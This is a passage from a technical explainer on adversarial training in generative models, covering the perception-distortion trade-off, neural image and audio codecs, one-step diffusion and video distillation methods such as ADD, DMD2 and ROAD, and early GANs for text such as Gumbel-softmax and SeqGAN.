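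Blau and Michaeli prove that *P*(*D*) never rises as *D* grows, for any distortion measure, and that it is convex for most common distances between distributions. The second row of the table shows why it is convex. Switching at random between two systems gives a distortion halfway between theirs and a distance from the real distribution at most halfway between theirs. On a convex curve, a system that is already very accurate has to give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy.

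However, perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error, a loss of about 3 decibels in PSNR. A system that picks at random among the originals consistent with its input, each with its probability given that input, has exactly twice the minimum, as in the pixel example. On the 100 photographs, SRGAN's PSNR was 2.4 decibels below that of the network trained on squared error alone.

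An adversarial loss moves a system along this curve because it estimates the distance between the two distributions. Training on

$$L = L_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

therefore approximates the constrained problem above, with a larger λ corresponding to a larger permitted distortion. Blau and Michaeli trained a Wasserstein GAN to remove noise from handwritten digits, using values of λ from 0 to 0.3. As λ rose, the digits changed from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate, close to the theoretical curve. One of these networks had the same squared error as a method that always picks the most probable digit, and its outputs were far closer to the real distribution.

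*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) draws the consequence for compressors: improving the distortion measure will not remove the artefacts unless the code is detailed enough to reproduce the input perfectly. Blau and Michaeli later extended the trade-off to include the length of the code, as *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes. The extended problem is to minimise distortion subject to

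$$I(X; \hat{X}) \le R, \qquad d(p_{\text{out}}, p_{\text{orig}}) \le P$$

where *I* is the amount of information that the output carries about the original, *R* is the budget of bits and *P* is the permitted distance from the real distribution. A larger budget leaves less for the decoder to guess, so the discriminator matters most when compression is strong.

### Image autoencoders

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used a discriminator to train VQGAN, a compressor that shrinks pictures enough for a transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, to generate them. VQGAN turns a 256×256 picture into a 16×16 grid and replaces the numbers at each position with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. With 16,384 entries, each position takes 14 bits, so the whole picture takes 448 bytes, down from 196,608 uncompressed. The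 transformer learns to predict the grid one entry at a time, as it would predict words, and VQGAN's decoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

Choosing the nearest codebook entry is a discrete step without a useful gradient. Training bypasses it by copying the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. The decoder's output is still continuous, so a discriminator can train the compressor in the usual way. The loss is

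$$L = L_{\text{perceptual}} + L_{\text{codebook}} + \lambda L_{\text{GAN}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{perceptual}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{GAN}} \rVert + \delta}$$

The perceptual loss compares the original and reconstructed pictures using features from a pretrained network, and the codebook loss pulls the encoder's outputs and the codebook entries together. The GAN loss comes from a patch discriminator. The weight λ gives the perceptual and GAN losses equal influence, based on their gradients at the decoder's last layer, and a tiny δ prevents division by zero. Esser and colleagues recommend leaving the discriminator out for at least the first pass through the data, since longer warm-ups generally improved the reconstructions.

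"Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis" compares VQGAN with the autoencoder of DALL·E, OpenAI's first text-to-image model, using the FID between reconstructed ImageNet pictures and the originals. DALL·E's autoencoder was trained without a perceptual or adversarial loss.

| Compressor | Codes per picture | Codebook entries | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E's autoencoder | 1,024 | 8,192 | 32.01 |
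| VQGAN | 1,024 | 8,192 | 1.49 |
| VQGAN | 256 | 16,384 | 4.98 |
| VQGAN | 256 | 1,024 | 7.94 |

VQGAN had a much better FID even with a quarter of the codes. The comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the perceptual loss and the networks also differ. FID measures how realistic the pictures look as a set, not how closely each one matches its original.

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion generate compressed images, and their decoders are also trained with perceptual and adversarial losses. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the usual encoder with pretrained image networks such as DINOv2, but still trains the decoder on absolute pixel differences, a perceptual loss and a GAN loss with VQGAN's adaptive weight. Its discriminator also contains a pretrained network, which stabilised training and kept the decoder from producing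 patterns that fool the discriminator.

Designers disagree about when to add the discriminator. *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers* (2025) adds it after 100 of 200 passes through the training data, while *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) uses it from the first of 670,000 steps.

### From pictures to sound

*Taming Visually Guided Sound Generation* (2021) applied VQGAN to spectrograms. It could keep the patch discriminator, which learns from whatever data it receives, but had to replace the perceptual loss, which relied on a network trained on ImageNet photographs, with one based on an audio network.

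Codecs for raw sound have to use short codes. A recording with 24,000 readings per second at 16 bits each takes 384 kilobits per second (kbps), and *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) compressed such recordings to between 3 and 18 kbps. At 6 kbps, its encoder produces 75 frames per second with 80 bits each. A single codebook would need 2^80 entries, so SoundStream uses eight codebooks of 1,024 entries, and each after the first encodes the error left by those before it.

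Zeghidour and colleagues cite the perception–distortion trade-off as the basis for their objective:

$$L_G = L_{\text{adv}} + 100\,L_{\text{feat}} + L_{\text{rec}}$$

SoundStream's training loss combines an adversarial loss, a feature-matching loss and a reconstruction loss on mel-spectrograms at several resolutions. It uses MelGAN's three waveform discriminators and adds a fourth, which judges a spectrogram that includes the phase. In listening tests, SoundStream at 3 kbps beat Opus, a codec that YouTube and Zoom use, at 12 kbps, and came close to EVS, a standard codec for phone calls, at 9.6 kbps. These tests compared whole codecs, so they don't show how much the discriminators add.

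*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) introduced a *balancer* to make so many losses easier to balance in its codec, EnCodec. The balancer rescales the gradient of each loss so that the loss's weight sets its share of the total. The weights are 0.1 for the waveform loss, 1 for the spectrogram loss, and 3 each for the adversarial and feature-matching losses, so about 85% of the training signal at the decoder's output comes from the discriminators. The discriminators also tended to overpower the decoder, so Défossez and colleagues updated them in only two out of three steps on average.

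They then tested several sets of discriminators. SI-SNR measures how closely the decoded waveform matches the original. In the MUSHRA test, listeners rate clips from 0 to 100.

| Discriminators | SI-SNR | MUSHRA |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-period only | 7.35 | 60.7 |
| Waveform at several resolutions, one spectrogram | 5.99 | 62.9 |
| Spectrograms at several resolutions | 6.67 | 77.5 |
| Spectrograms at several resolutions and multi-period | 6.55 | 79.0 |

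The version of EnCodec with the most accurate waveform had the lowest rating. The multi-period discriminator, which mattered most for HiFi-GAN's speech, added little to EnCodec. The test material may explain part of the difference, because EnCodec has to handle music and general sound as well as speech.

### Dropping the reconstruction loss

*Moshi* (2024) took the trade-off to its extreme by training a codec without a reconstruction loss. The codec, Mimi, is part of a model that holds spoken conversations, and it compresses speech to 1.1 kbps, about 1/350 of the raw recording's bitrate. The paper compares a version trained with EnCodec's mix of losses to one trained with only the adversarial and feature-matching losses. Twenty listeners rated how similar each clip was to the original, from 0 to 100.

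| Version | ViSQOL (automatic similarity score) | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| With reconstruction loss | 2.82 | 58.8 |
| Without reconstruction loss | 1.84 | 81.0 |
| Original recordings | | 90.6 |

The ViSQOL score fell sharply while listeners' ratings rose by 22 points. The version with the reconstruction loss scored 64.0 in a separate listening test in the same work, so ratings shift by several points between tests, but not by 22. Anyone choosing between versions by ViSQOL alone, as Zeghidour and colleagues did for SoundStream, would have rejected the better codec.

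The feature-matching loss still compares the output with the original, using the discriminator's internal features, so the experiment doesn't show that a codec can be trained without such a comparison. Listeners judged similarity as well as realism, so the result suggests that these learned features were a better guide to what people hear than the spectrogram loss.

Recent audio models still use discriminators, often after a long stage without them. To save computation, the audio compressor in *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) trains for 520,000 steps without discriminators, then for 500,000 steps with them. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) also adds them in a second stage. *UniSRCodec* (2026), which compresses mel-spectrograms, reports that the reconstructed spectrograms are too smooth when it trains without a discriminator. Adversarial training still needs measures to keep it stable. *LLM-Codec* (2026)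 trains its discriminators alone for the first 10,000 steps, applies the R1 penalty every 16 steps, and pauses adversarial updates for 500 steps whenever the feature-matching loss exceeds 99% of the total.

### Decoders without a discriminator

The trade-off theorem doesn't require a discriminator. Any decoder that draws a plausible original at random, instead of averaging, can reach perfect realism, and diffusion models can do this. In the pixel example, a diffusion decoder's squared-error loss still trains it to predict an average at every step, but only over the originals that fit both the code and the partly denoised row. Once that row shows where the edge is, only one original fits.

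FlowDec is an audio codec that uses a flow-matching model instead of discriminators. Its designers took DAC, a codec normally trained with discriminators, and trained it without any adversarial losses. The flow-matching model then turns the decoder's output into natural-sounding audio. The designers wanted to avoid the complicated set of discriminators and weights that codecs need to prevent instability and mode collapse. In 2025 they noted that diffusion had not yet affected audio codecs as much as it had image and audio generation.

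For images, *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) trains a diffusion decoder that receives the code as an extra input. Such decoders normally need several passes, but *SSDD* (2025) decodes in one. A decoder trained on squared error alone would output the blurred average again if it went from pure noise to a picture in one step. SSDD combines the flow-matching loss with a perceptual loss, weighted 0.5, and a loss, weighted 0.25, that stabilises the transformer in the middle of its decoder. Its perceptual loss still relies on a pretrained image network to determine which differences matter, so the method is harder to apply to data without such networks.

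*WeTok* (2025) keeps the discriminator but also gives the decoder random noise, so that one code can produce different pictures. Earlier decoders for discrete codes, including VQGAN's, always produce the same picture from the same code.

The evidence doesn't yet clearly favour either approach. The most closely matched comparison is still Zhou and colleagues' test of vocoders, in which the GAN version sounded better but trained much more slowly. Large systems released in 2026, including MOSS-TTS and Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation, still train their compressors with discriminators.

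### Invented detail

Both approaches produce detail that the code doesn't contain. In the pixel example, a decoder that draws a sharp row at random puts the edge in the wrong place half the time, and viewers can't tell from the output. The grey band is less pleasant to look at, but it shows where the edge's position is uncertain.

Invented texture matters little in a holiday photograph or a phone call if it is plausible. A sharpened picture of a number plate, however, could show a clear but wrong digit. Ledig and colleagues warned in 2016 that methods which invent fine detail may be less suitable for medical uses or surveillance, and noted that text and structured scenes remained difficult. Blau and Michaeli likewise say that accuracy may matter more than realism in medical imaging. They recommend reporting a measure of each, because a convincing output can score well for realism and still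 be wrong.

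## Why do diffusion models for images and video use discriminators to reach one-step generation?

Diffusion models run a large network dozens of times for each sample, so generating a few seconds of 1280×720 video can take several minutes on a high-end GPU (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*). Distillation speeds this up by training a *student* model to imitate the slow model, its *teacher*, in one or a few passes. A student trained only on the squared difference from the teacher's output produces blurry one-step samples, so developers have turned to discriminators. All seven fast versions of the image model SDXL that *ROAD* (October 2026) uses for comparison had a discriminator somewhere in their training.

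### Why a one-step copy blurs

Many diffusion samplers draw random numbers only at the start, so the teacher maps each noise input to one image. The student has a single correct answer for each input, unlike a decoder that has to guess what a short code left out. The student's images are still blurry because the teacher's mapping contains jumps that it can't reproduce.

In the earlier example, the data are the numbers −1 and 1, and the noise *z* comes from a bell curve. The teacher turns negative *z* into −1 and positive *z* into 1. Suppose that the student's output can change at most twice as fast as its input. The student with the lowest squared error then outputs 2*z* for *z* between −0.5 and 0.5, and the correct value everywhere else. About 38% of its samples fall between the two real values. In pictures, these samples would be blends of two different images. Lin and colleagues attribute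 the blur to this limit on how fast the student's output can change and to imperfect optimisation.

A discriminator doesn't require the student to keep the teacher's pairing of noise and images. It gives a value such as 0.3 a low score because that value never occurs in the real data. The student's output still has to cross from −1 to 1 somewhere, but the student can move the crossing to inputs that rarely occur. If it crosses between *z* = 1.5 and *z* = 2.5, only 6% of its samples fall between the real values, but it produces 1 in only 0.6% of cases. The samples become more realistic but less varied.

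### Scores and discriminators

Distribution matching distillation (DMD), introduced in 2023, also compares distributions, but it doesn't need a discriminator. It relies on the *score* of a noisy sample, the direction of change that raises its log-probability fastest, which a diffusion model's denoising prediction reveals. DMD adds noise to the student's output and computes two scores, one from the frozen teacher and one from a second diffusion model that keeps training on the student's latest output. It then moves the student's samples along the difference:

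$$s_{\text{teacher}}(x) - s_{\text{student}}(x) = \nabla_x \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{p_{\text{student}}(x)}$$

*Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) explains that the added noise makes the two distributions overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed adding noise in GANs for the same reason.

The right-hand side contains a density ratio, which a perfect discriminator also provides as *D*/(1 − *D*). A discriminator that separates noisy teacher samples from noisy student samples would therefore give the same direction as the two diffusion models. *DMAD* (2026) uses this to replace both score estimates with one discriminator. One of its outputs compares the student's samples with the teacher's, and another compares them with real data. The student's loss is linear in the discriminator's raw outputs, because the usual non-saturating loss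 would multiply each sample's gradient by 1 − *D*.

Plain DMD learns only from the teacher, so it inherits the teacher's errors, whereas a discriminator can learn from real images.

### Adversarial Diffusion Distillation

Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, combined the two kinds of signal. Their method, ADD, produced the one-step image model SDXL-Turbo. The student starts as a copy of a trained diffusion model, and each training step goes as follows:

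1. Add noise to a real image, up to pure noise, and let the student remove it in one pass.
2. Have the discriminator score the result.
3. Add noise to the result, let the frozen teacher remove it, and measure the squared distance between the teacher's output and the student's.
4. Update the student on the adversarial loss plus 2.5 times this distance.

ADD uses a *projected* discriminator, a design that Projected GAN introduced in 2021. A frozen network, trained beforehand to recognise what pictures show, turns each image into features. Only small add-on networks, or *heads*, learn to tell the features of real images from those of generated ones. In ADD, the frozen network is the image encoder DINOv2.

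Sauer and colleagues tested the parts separately. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and higher is better.

| Student's starting point | Losses | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Both | 293.6 | 0.065 |
| Trained diffusion model | Distillation only | 315.6 | 0.076 |
| Trained diffusion model | Adversarial only | 20.8 | 0.315 |
| Trained diffusion model | Both | 20.6 | 0.319 |

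Starting from a trained diffusion model matters because it lets the student skip the early phase of training, in which a discriminator easily rejects everything. The diffusion model has already learned what objects look like and how captions relate to them, so the discriminator mostly has to correct the errors introduced by generating in a single pass.

Sauer and colleagues conclude that both losses are essential, but the last two rows barely differ. The teacher mainly helps the student follow captions. Two other ways of weighting the distillation loss raised the CLIP score to 0.325 and 0.327 but slightly worsened the FID, to 22.3 and 21.8. In a test with human judges, the larger ADD model with one step beat every other fast model but lost to its teacher, SDXL. With four steps, it beat SDXL at 512×512 pixels.

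These students generate compressed images, so a discriminator that takes pixels as input also needs a decoder, which uses memory and time. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) suggests that this is why SDXL-Turbo was limited to 512 pixels. SDXL-Lightning's discriminator reuses part of the diffusion model and works directly on compressed images. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) does the same with a larger model and reports that SD3-Turbo matches its teacher's image quality in four steps.

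### DMD2

The original DMD needed an extra regression loss to remain stable, which required a large set of noise inputs paired with the teacher's images. Building that set for SDXL would take about 700 GPU-days. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) removed the regression loss and added a discriminator trained on real images. The discriminator is a small branch on the diffusion model that tracks the student's output.

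On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, dropping the regression loss worsened the one-step FID from 2.62 to 3.48. Updating the tracking model five times for each student update brought it back to 2.61, and adding the discriminator lowered it to 1.51. The discriminator without distribution matching gave 2.56, so the combination was much better than either method alone. With longer training, the FID reached 1.28, compared with 1.36 for the teacher's best sampler, which needs 511 network passes.

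The same test on four-step SDXL shows what each signal contributes. Patch FID compares small crops and is more sensitive to fine detail.

| Version | FID | Patch FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching and discriminator | 19.32 | 20.86 | 0.332 |
| Without the discriminator | 26.90 | 27.66 | 0.328 |
| Without distribution matching | 13.77 | 27.96 | 0.307 |

Without the discriminator, the pictures were too smooth and too saturated. Removing distribution matching instead gave the best FID of the three, but the pictures looked worse and followed the captions less closely. Yin and colleagues point out that a pure GAN has no natural counterpart to *classifier-free guidance*, in which a diffusion model exaggerates the difference between its predictions with and without the caption. The teacher's score can include this exaggeration, whereas a discriminator trained on real images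 pulls the student only towards ordinary photographs.

The later *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) found that an adversarial stage before distribution matching also helps. This stage raised the CLIP score of a one-step SDXL student from 32.7 to 34.5 (on a scale 100 times larger).

### From video GANs to post-training

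GANs generated video in one pass long before diffusion models did. Early ones treated time as a third dimension for their convolutions, or generated motion and appearance separately, and StyleGAN-V later treated time as continuous. These GANs reached resolutions of up to 1024 pixels, but only on narrow kinds of footage, such as talking heads, and their quality is poor by current standards. Video is hard to generate because two seconds at 1280×720 contain about 135 million colour values, and the frames must be consistent with one another as well as realistic.

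Lin and colleagues' method, adversarial post-training (APT), starts from a trained text-to-video diffusion model and continues training it with a GAN loss on real data, without a teacher. Adversarial training collapsed when they applied it to the diffusion model directly, so they first distilled the model to one step with squared error. The distilled model produced very blurry output but gave the generator a stable starting point. The discriminator is another copy of the diffusion model, so each network has eight billion parameters.

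At this size, the standard R1 penalty on the discriminator's slope was impractical, because common software for large transformers doesn't support the second differentiation it needs. Lin and colleagues replaced it with a comparison of two scores:

$$L_{\text{aR1}} = \big(D(x) - D(x + \epsilon)\big)^2$$

Here *ε* is a small amount of random noise, so the difference between the scores is close to the slope times *ε*, and the average of this loss is proportional to the squared slope. Without the penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plates of colour.

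The adversarial stage was short, with 350 generator updates on images and 300 on video, though the video stage took 1,024 GPUs. The resulting model generates two seconds of 1280×720 video at 24 frames per second in one pass. Human judges compared its output with the original model's 25-step output. The score is the fast model's wins minus its losses, divided by the total number of comparisons, including ties.

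| Output | Visual fidelity | Structural integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 1 step | +37.2% | −13.1% |
| Video, 2 steps | +32.3% | −31.3% |
| Video, 1 step | +10.4% | −38.5% |

The post-trained model was better than its slow original on texture, colour and realism, which was not true of any of the seven other one-step image models in the study. It was worse at the shapes of objects and bodies, especially in motion, and followed the text less closely. When Lin and colleagues changed the noise input gradually, malformed objects often appeared as the picture changed from one subject to another, while the diffusion model switched more sharply. This is the crossing problem from the two-number example, and Lin and colleagues suspect a single pass has too little capacity for such switches.

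A live or interactive system can't wait for a whole clip, so it has to generate video piece by piece. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025) extended the method to this case. Its generator makes one compressed frame per pass and conditions each frame on the ones it has already made.

### One-Forcing

In *One-Forcing*, Feng, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied why quality drops so sharply when frame-by-frame video models go from four steps to one. They measured how far the teacher's path from noise to video departs from a straight line. In the video model Wan2.1, 92.5% of the departure occurs in the noisiest tenth of the path, where a one-step student begins. An image model showed no such concentration. Straightening the teacher's path between the same start and end points raised a four-step student's score on VBench, which automatically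 tests video quality and agreement with the text, from 61.16 to 71.11 after brief training.

This favours methods that match distributions without requiring the student to follow the path. Feng and colleagues combined DMD with a discriminator trained on real videos. As in DMD2, the discriminator is a branch of the tracking model. The table compares models by VBench score.

| Model | Steps | Discriminator | VBench |
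|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 50 | No | 84.26 |
| Self Forcing | 4 | No | 83.46 |
| Self Forcing | 1 | No | 77.18 |
| Adversarial Self-Distillation | 1 | Yes, without real videos | 79.12 |
| One-Forcing, three compressed frames at a time | 1 | Yes | 81.60 |
| One-Forcing, one compressed frame at a time | 1 | Yes | 83.76 |

In a separate test that changed only the loss, the discriminator raised the score from 75.27 to 80.36. Some of One-Forcing's lead comes instead from a technique that improves the first frame at generation time. Without it, one version's score fell from 83.30 to 80.69.

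The discriminator's reference data also matter. Adversarial Self-Distillation trains its discriminator to distinguish the student's output from the output of a model that takes one more step. The two are so alike that the discriminator's average scores for them differed by about 0.001 throughout training, compared with 1.53 for One-Forcing, so it gave the student almost no useful training signal.

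Generating one compressed frame at a time also kept training stable without R1 or R2 penalties and shortened training from 750 iterations to 200. Feng and colleagues suspect that shorter pieces make it easier to trace a low score for the whole clip back to the frame that caused it. But *AAD-1* (2026), which also pairs a frame-by-frame generator with a discriminator that scores the whole clip, needed noise in the discriminator's input and approximate penalties.

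### One adversarial loss: ROAD

By 2024, most methods combined adversarial training with other techniques. *ROAD* tests whether adversarial training alone is enough for one-step generation. The student starts as a copy of the teacher, SDXL, and then trains without it, using only a GAN loss on real images with captions. *ROAD* argues that earlier attempts failed because of the discriminator's design.

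Like ADD, ROAD uses a projected discriminator, but builds it on DINOv3, a newer encoder. DINOv3 represents an image as a grid of *tokens*, lists of numbers that each describe a small area of the image in its context. The discriminator's trainable heads take tokens from four depths of the encoder as input. The table compares designs for these heads.

| Design of the heads | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
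| Convolutional | 24.8 million | 19.02 |
| Deeper convolutional | 54.8 million | 21.52 |
| Plain Transformer | 54.4 million | Training collapsed |
| ViTGAN, an earlier stabilised Transformer | 54.3 million | 15.40 |
| ROAD's Transformer with a limited slope | 54.3 million | 14.54 |

Convolution combines neighbouring tokens, which suits raw pixels. DINOv3's features already combine information from neighbouring pixels, so it is more useful to combine tokens with related content, as a Transformer's attention does. But ordinary attention has no overall limit on how much its output can change when its input changes, which probably explains the collapse. ROAD limits this change in three ways. It applies spectral normalisation to every learned matrix, scales the vectors that attention compares so that each has length one, and starts each layer as a small correction to its input. Letting each image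 token attend to the individual words of the caption then raised the CLIP score from 0.320 to 0.331, compared with 0.322 when using a single summary of the caption.

### Why redrawing the mixing stopped the decline

Even with these heads, training improved quickly and then slowly deteriorated. ROAD attributes this to a part of projected discriminators that earlier work had left unchanged, a fixed random matrix between the encoder and the heads. The matrix mixes the features so that the heads can't rely on a few dominant ones, but any random matrix amplifies some directions in feature space and shrinks others. Errors along a shrunken direction barely affect the heads' output, and the correction that flows back to the generator shrinks by the same factor.

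In ROAD's simplified model, an error along a direction with amplification λ therefore decays as $e^{-\lambda^2 t}$. At time *t* = 5, less than 1% of the original error remains along a direction with amplification 1, while 95% remains along one with amplification 0.1. Redrawing the matrix lets each direction be strongly amplified at some point. If a new matrix swaps the two amplifications halfway through, both errors fall to about 8%.

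ROAD redraws it every 5,000 steps and keeps the generator, the heads and the optimiser's state. This improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08 and removed the late decline. Two standard remedies for an overfitted discriminator, which randomly alter its input images, left the FID at 14.46 and 14.38, so ordinary memorisation of the training images is unlikely to have caused the decline.

Other tests are less conclusive. The gap between the average scores of real and generated images was about 5 with the training matrix and about 0 with fresh matrices, but heads trained with one matrix would probably fail with another in any case. *ROAD* presents its full account, that the generator and discriminator adapt to one view of the features until quality erodes, as an inference from several tests, not a proof.

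ROAD's last change is to the R1 penalty. The heads give a separate score to each part of the image. The usual penalty applies to the slope of the average score, so it is zero when a change in the image raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1. ROAD instead penalises the slope of every score. To save compute, it gives each score a random sign and squares the slope of the signed sum. In the example, the result is 0 or 4 with equal probability, which averages to 2, the sum of the two squared slopes. This change brought the FID to 11.03.

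On the same test, SDXL scored 19.29 with many steps and DMD2 scored 19.01 in one. ROAD matched the best FID of a DMD2 run in less than a ninth of the GPU time. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached 13.73 in one step, against 18.01 for the 40-step teacher. These figures slightly overstate ROAD's performance, since they come from whichever saved version had the best FID. Its CLIP score on SDXL was 0.338, above the teacher's 0.331, while DMD2's pure GAN scored only 0.307. Much of the earlier weakness in following captions therefore came from how the discriminator received the text.

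### Discriminators for models that keep their steps

If a discriminator only compensated for missing steps, it would not help a model that takes all of them. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on flow-matching models that take dozens or hundreds of steps, using a method that extends the adversarial flow models discussed earlier to continuous time.

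Ordinary flow matching trains a network to predict velocities by minimizing squared error. With unlimited capacity, the network would reach the same answer under many ways of weighting the errors, but a real network always leaves some error, and the weighting determines where that error falls. Squared error weights all errors equally, regardless of their effect on the picture.

Lin and colleagues let a discriminator learn what to penalise. It assigns a height *D*(*x*, *t*) to every point *x* and time *t*, and its judgment of a velocity *v* is the rate at which the height changes along it:

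$$D'(v) = \frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\, v + \frac{\partial D}{\partial t}$$

Training pushes this rate towards 1 for true velocities and towards −1 for the generator's, while the generator learns to bring its own rate to 1. This training ran for ten epochs on two finished models, SiT, which generates compressed images, and JiT, which generates pixels. The control was to continue ordinary training for the same time. The FIDs are for ImageNet at 256×256.

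| Model | Original, no guidance | After ordinary training | After adversarial training | Best with guidance, before | Best with guidance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 8.26 | 8.64 | 3.63 | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| JiT | 7.17 | 9.30 | 3.57 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The control shows that the gain came from the adversarial loss, not extra training. The gain was large without guidance and much smaller with it, which suggests that guidance and the discriminator correct some of the same errors. Without guidance, recall rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for SiT and fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for JiT, so the adversarial loss did not cause a general collapse in variety.

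The method also raised the GenEval score of Z-Image, a 6-billion-parameter text-to-image model, from 0.81 to 0.85. GenEval checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions. But the method needs 16 discriminator updates for each generator update, and training diverged with 8. Models trained from scratch with it learned more slowly than with flow matching, so Lin and colleagues recommend it for refining a model that has already been trained.

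### Rivals and costs

One-step generation is possible without a discriminator. The original DMD reached an FID of 2.62 on ImageNet at 64×64 without one, and the best one-step ImageNet models of late 2026 don't use one either. But these models generate images from class labels, which is easier than generating images from captions or generating video. On video, Self Forcing comes close to a related 50-step model without a discriminator, but it takes four steps.

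For text-to-image generation, the ranking depends on the measure. SiD-DiT, a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained without a discriminator, has a much worse FID than ROAD (22.02 against 13.73) and a similar CLIP score (0.338 against 0.342). But it does better on all three automatic predictors of human preference that *ROAD* reports, including ImageReward (1.01 against 0.94). DMD2's ablation had shown the same split between FID and appeal. Lin and colleagues, explaining APT's weaker text alignment, noted that guidance makes images match their captions more strongly than real photographs do. A student that learns only from real images loses this stronger match.

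The loss of variety is harder to measure. *SDXL-Lightning* warns that an adversarial loss alone doesn't make the student cover everything its teacher can produce, and Yin and colleagues report slightly less varied images from DMD2 than from its teachers. Distribution matching carries the same risk, because it minimises KL($p_{\text{student}}$ ‖ $p_{\text{teacher}}$), which barely penalises the student for missing kinds of image. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) tries to recover the missing kinds without a discriminator. It adds a term to DMD that compares the teacher's scores at a real sample and at the student's sample, and pulls the student towards the real one. *ROAD* compares models on FID, caption match, aesthetics and predicted preference, none of which measures variety separately, so its low FID doesn't show how much of SDXL's variety remains in one-step generation.

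## Why did it fail for text, and what has worked since?

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built many GANs for text, but none clearly beat an ordinary language model trained by maximum likelihood. The gradient from the discriminator can't pass through a generated word, and workarounds make the training signal noisy or distorted, while maximum likelihood works very well for text. Since late 2025, adversarial training has had some success with the narrower task of teaching one already trained language model to answer like another.

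### The problem GANs were meant to solve

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In maximum-likelihood training, the model receives the beginning of a real sentence and learns to give the real next token a high probability. When it generates text, it continues its own words instead. An odd choice early on produces a beginning unlike any in the training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this gap between training and use *exposure bias*.

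A GAN's generator learns from text it has produced itself, so the gap between training and generation disappears. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave this as a main reason to try GANs on text. They also pointed out that there is no formula for scoring a finished poem or conversation, and that a discriminator could supply the score.

### Why a sampled word blocks the gradient

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random. Suppose it gives "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "horse" 0.2, and draws "cat". As with the three-outcome generator earlier, a small change to the parameters almost never changes the token drawn, so the generator's gradient is zero.

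The generator could instead pass its list of probabilities straight to the discriminator. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, describes how WGAN-GP did this for text generated character by character. This gives the generator a gradient, but each character in real text is encoded as a *one-hot* list, with a 1 for that character and 0 for all others. The discriminator can therefore recognise generated text by its fractions without learning anything about language.

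### Gumbel-softmax: a differentiable approximation

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, kept the random choice but made it smooth. Their method starts from an exact way of drawing from a list of probabilities π. Add a random number *g* to the logarithm of each probability, and pick the option with the largest sum. Each *g* is −log(−log *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The randomness now comes from outside the network, as it does in an image GAN, and only the step of picking the largest sum still blocks the gradient. Jang and colleagues replace that step with

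$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how close the list is to one-hot. If the random numbers for "cat", "dog" and "horse" are 0.09, 1.03 and −0.83, the sums are −0.61, −0.17 and −2.44, so an exact draw picks "dog", which has the largest sum.

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Horse |
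|---|---|---|---|
| Exact draw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

At a high temperature, the output is a blend of words that never occurs in real text. Lowering the temperature brings the output close to a single real word, but the gradient then varies greatly from sample to sample. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also propose a "straight-through" version, which passes on the exact word and uses the blend only to compute the gradient.

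On a model of handwritten digits with 20 discrete internal variables, their method reached a loss of 101.5, compared with 110.6 for a policy gradient. Sentences are much harder, because each word is a choice among thousands. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, tried the method in a GAN on arithmetic strings of at most 12 characters, such as "x+x-x/x". They also softened the real strings, giving the correct character a value of about 0.9 instead of 1. Some generated strings came close to the training data, but many broke the grammar, and Kusner and Hernández-Lobato presented the result as a proof of concept.

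### SeqGAN: the discriminator's score as a reward

SeqGAN instead uses the policy gradient, with the discriminator's score as the reward for each word. This method needs word probabilities, which a language model provides.

The discriminator scores complete sentences, but training has to assign credit to individual words. Yu and colleagues solve this with *rollouts*. For each word, the generator completes the sentence *N* times from that point, and the word's reward is the average score of the completed sentences:

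$$Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}_{1:T}\big)$$

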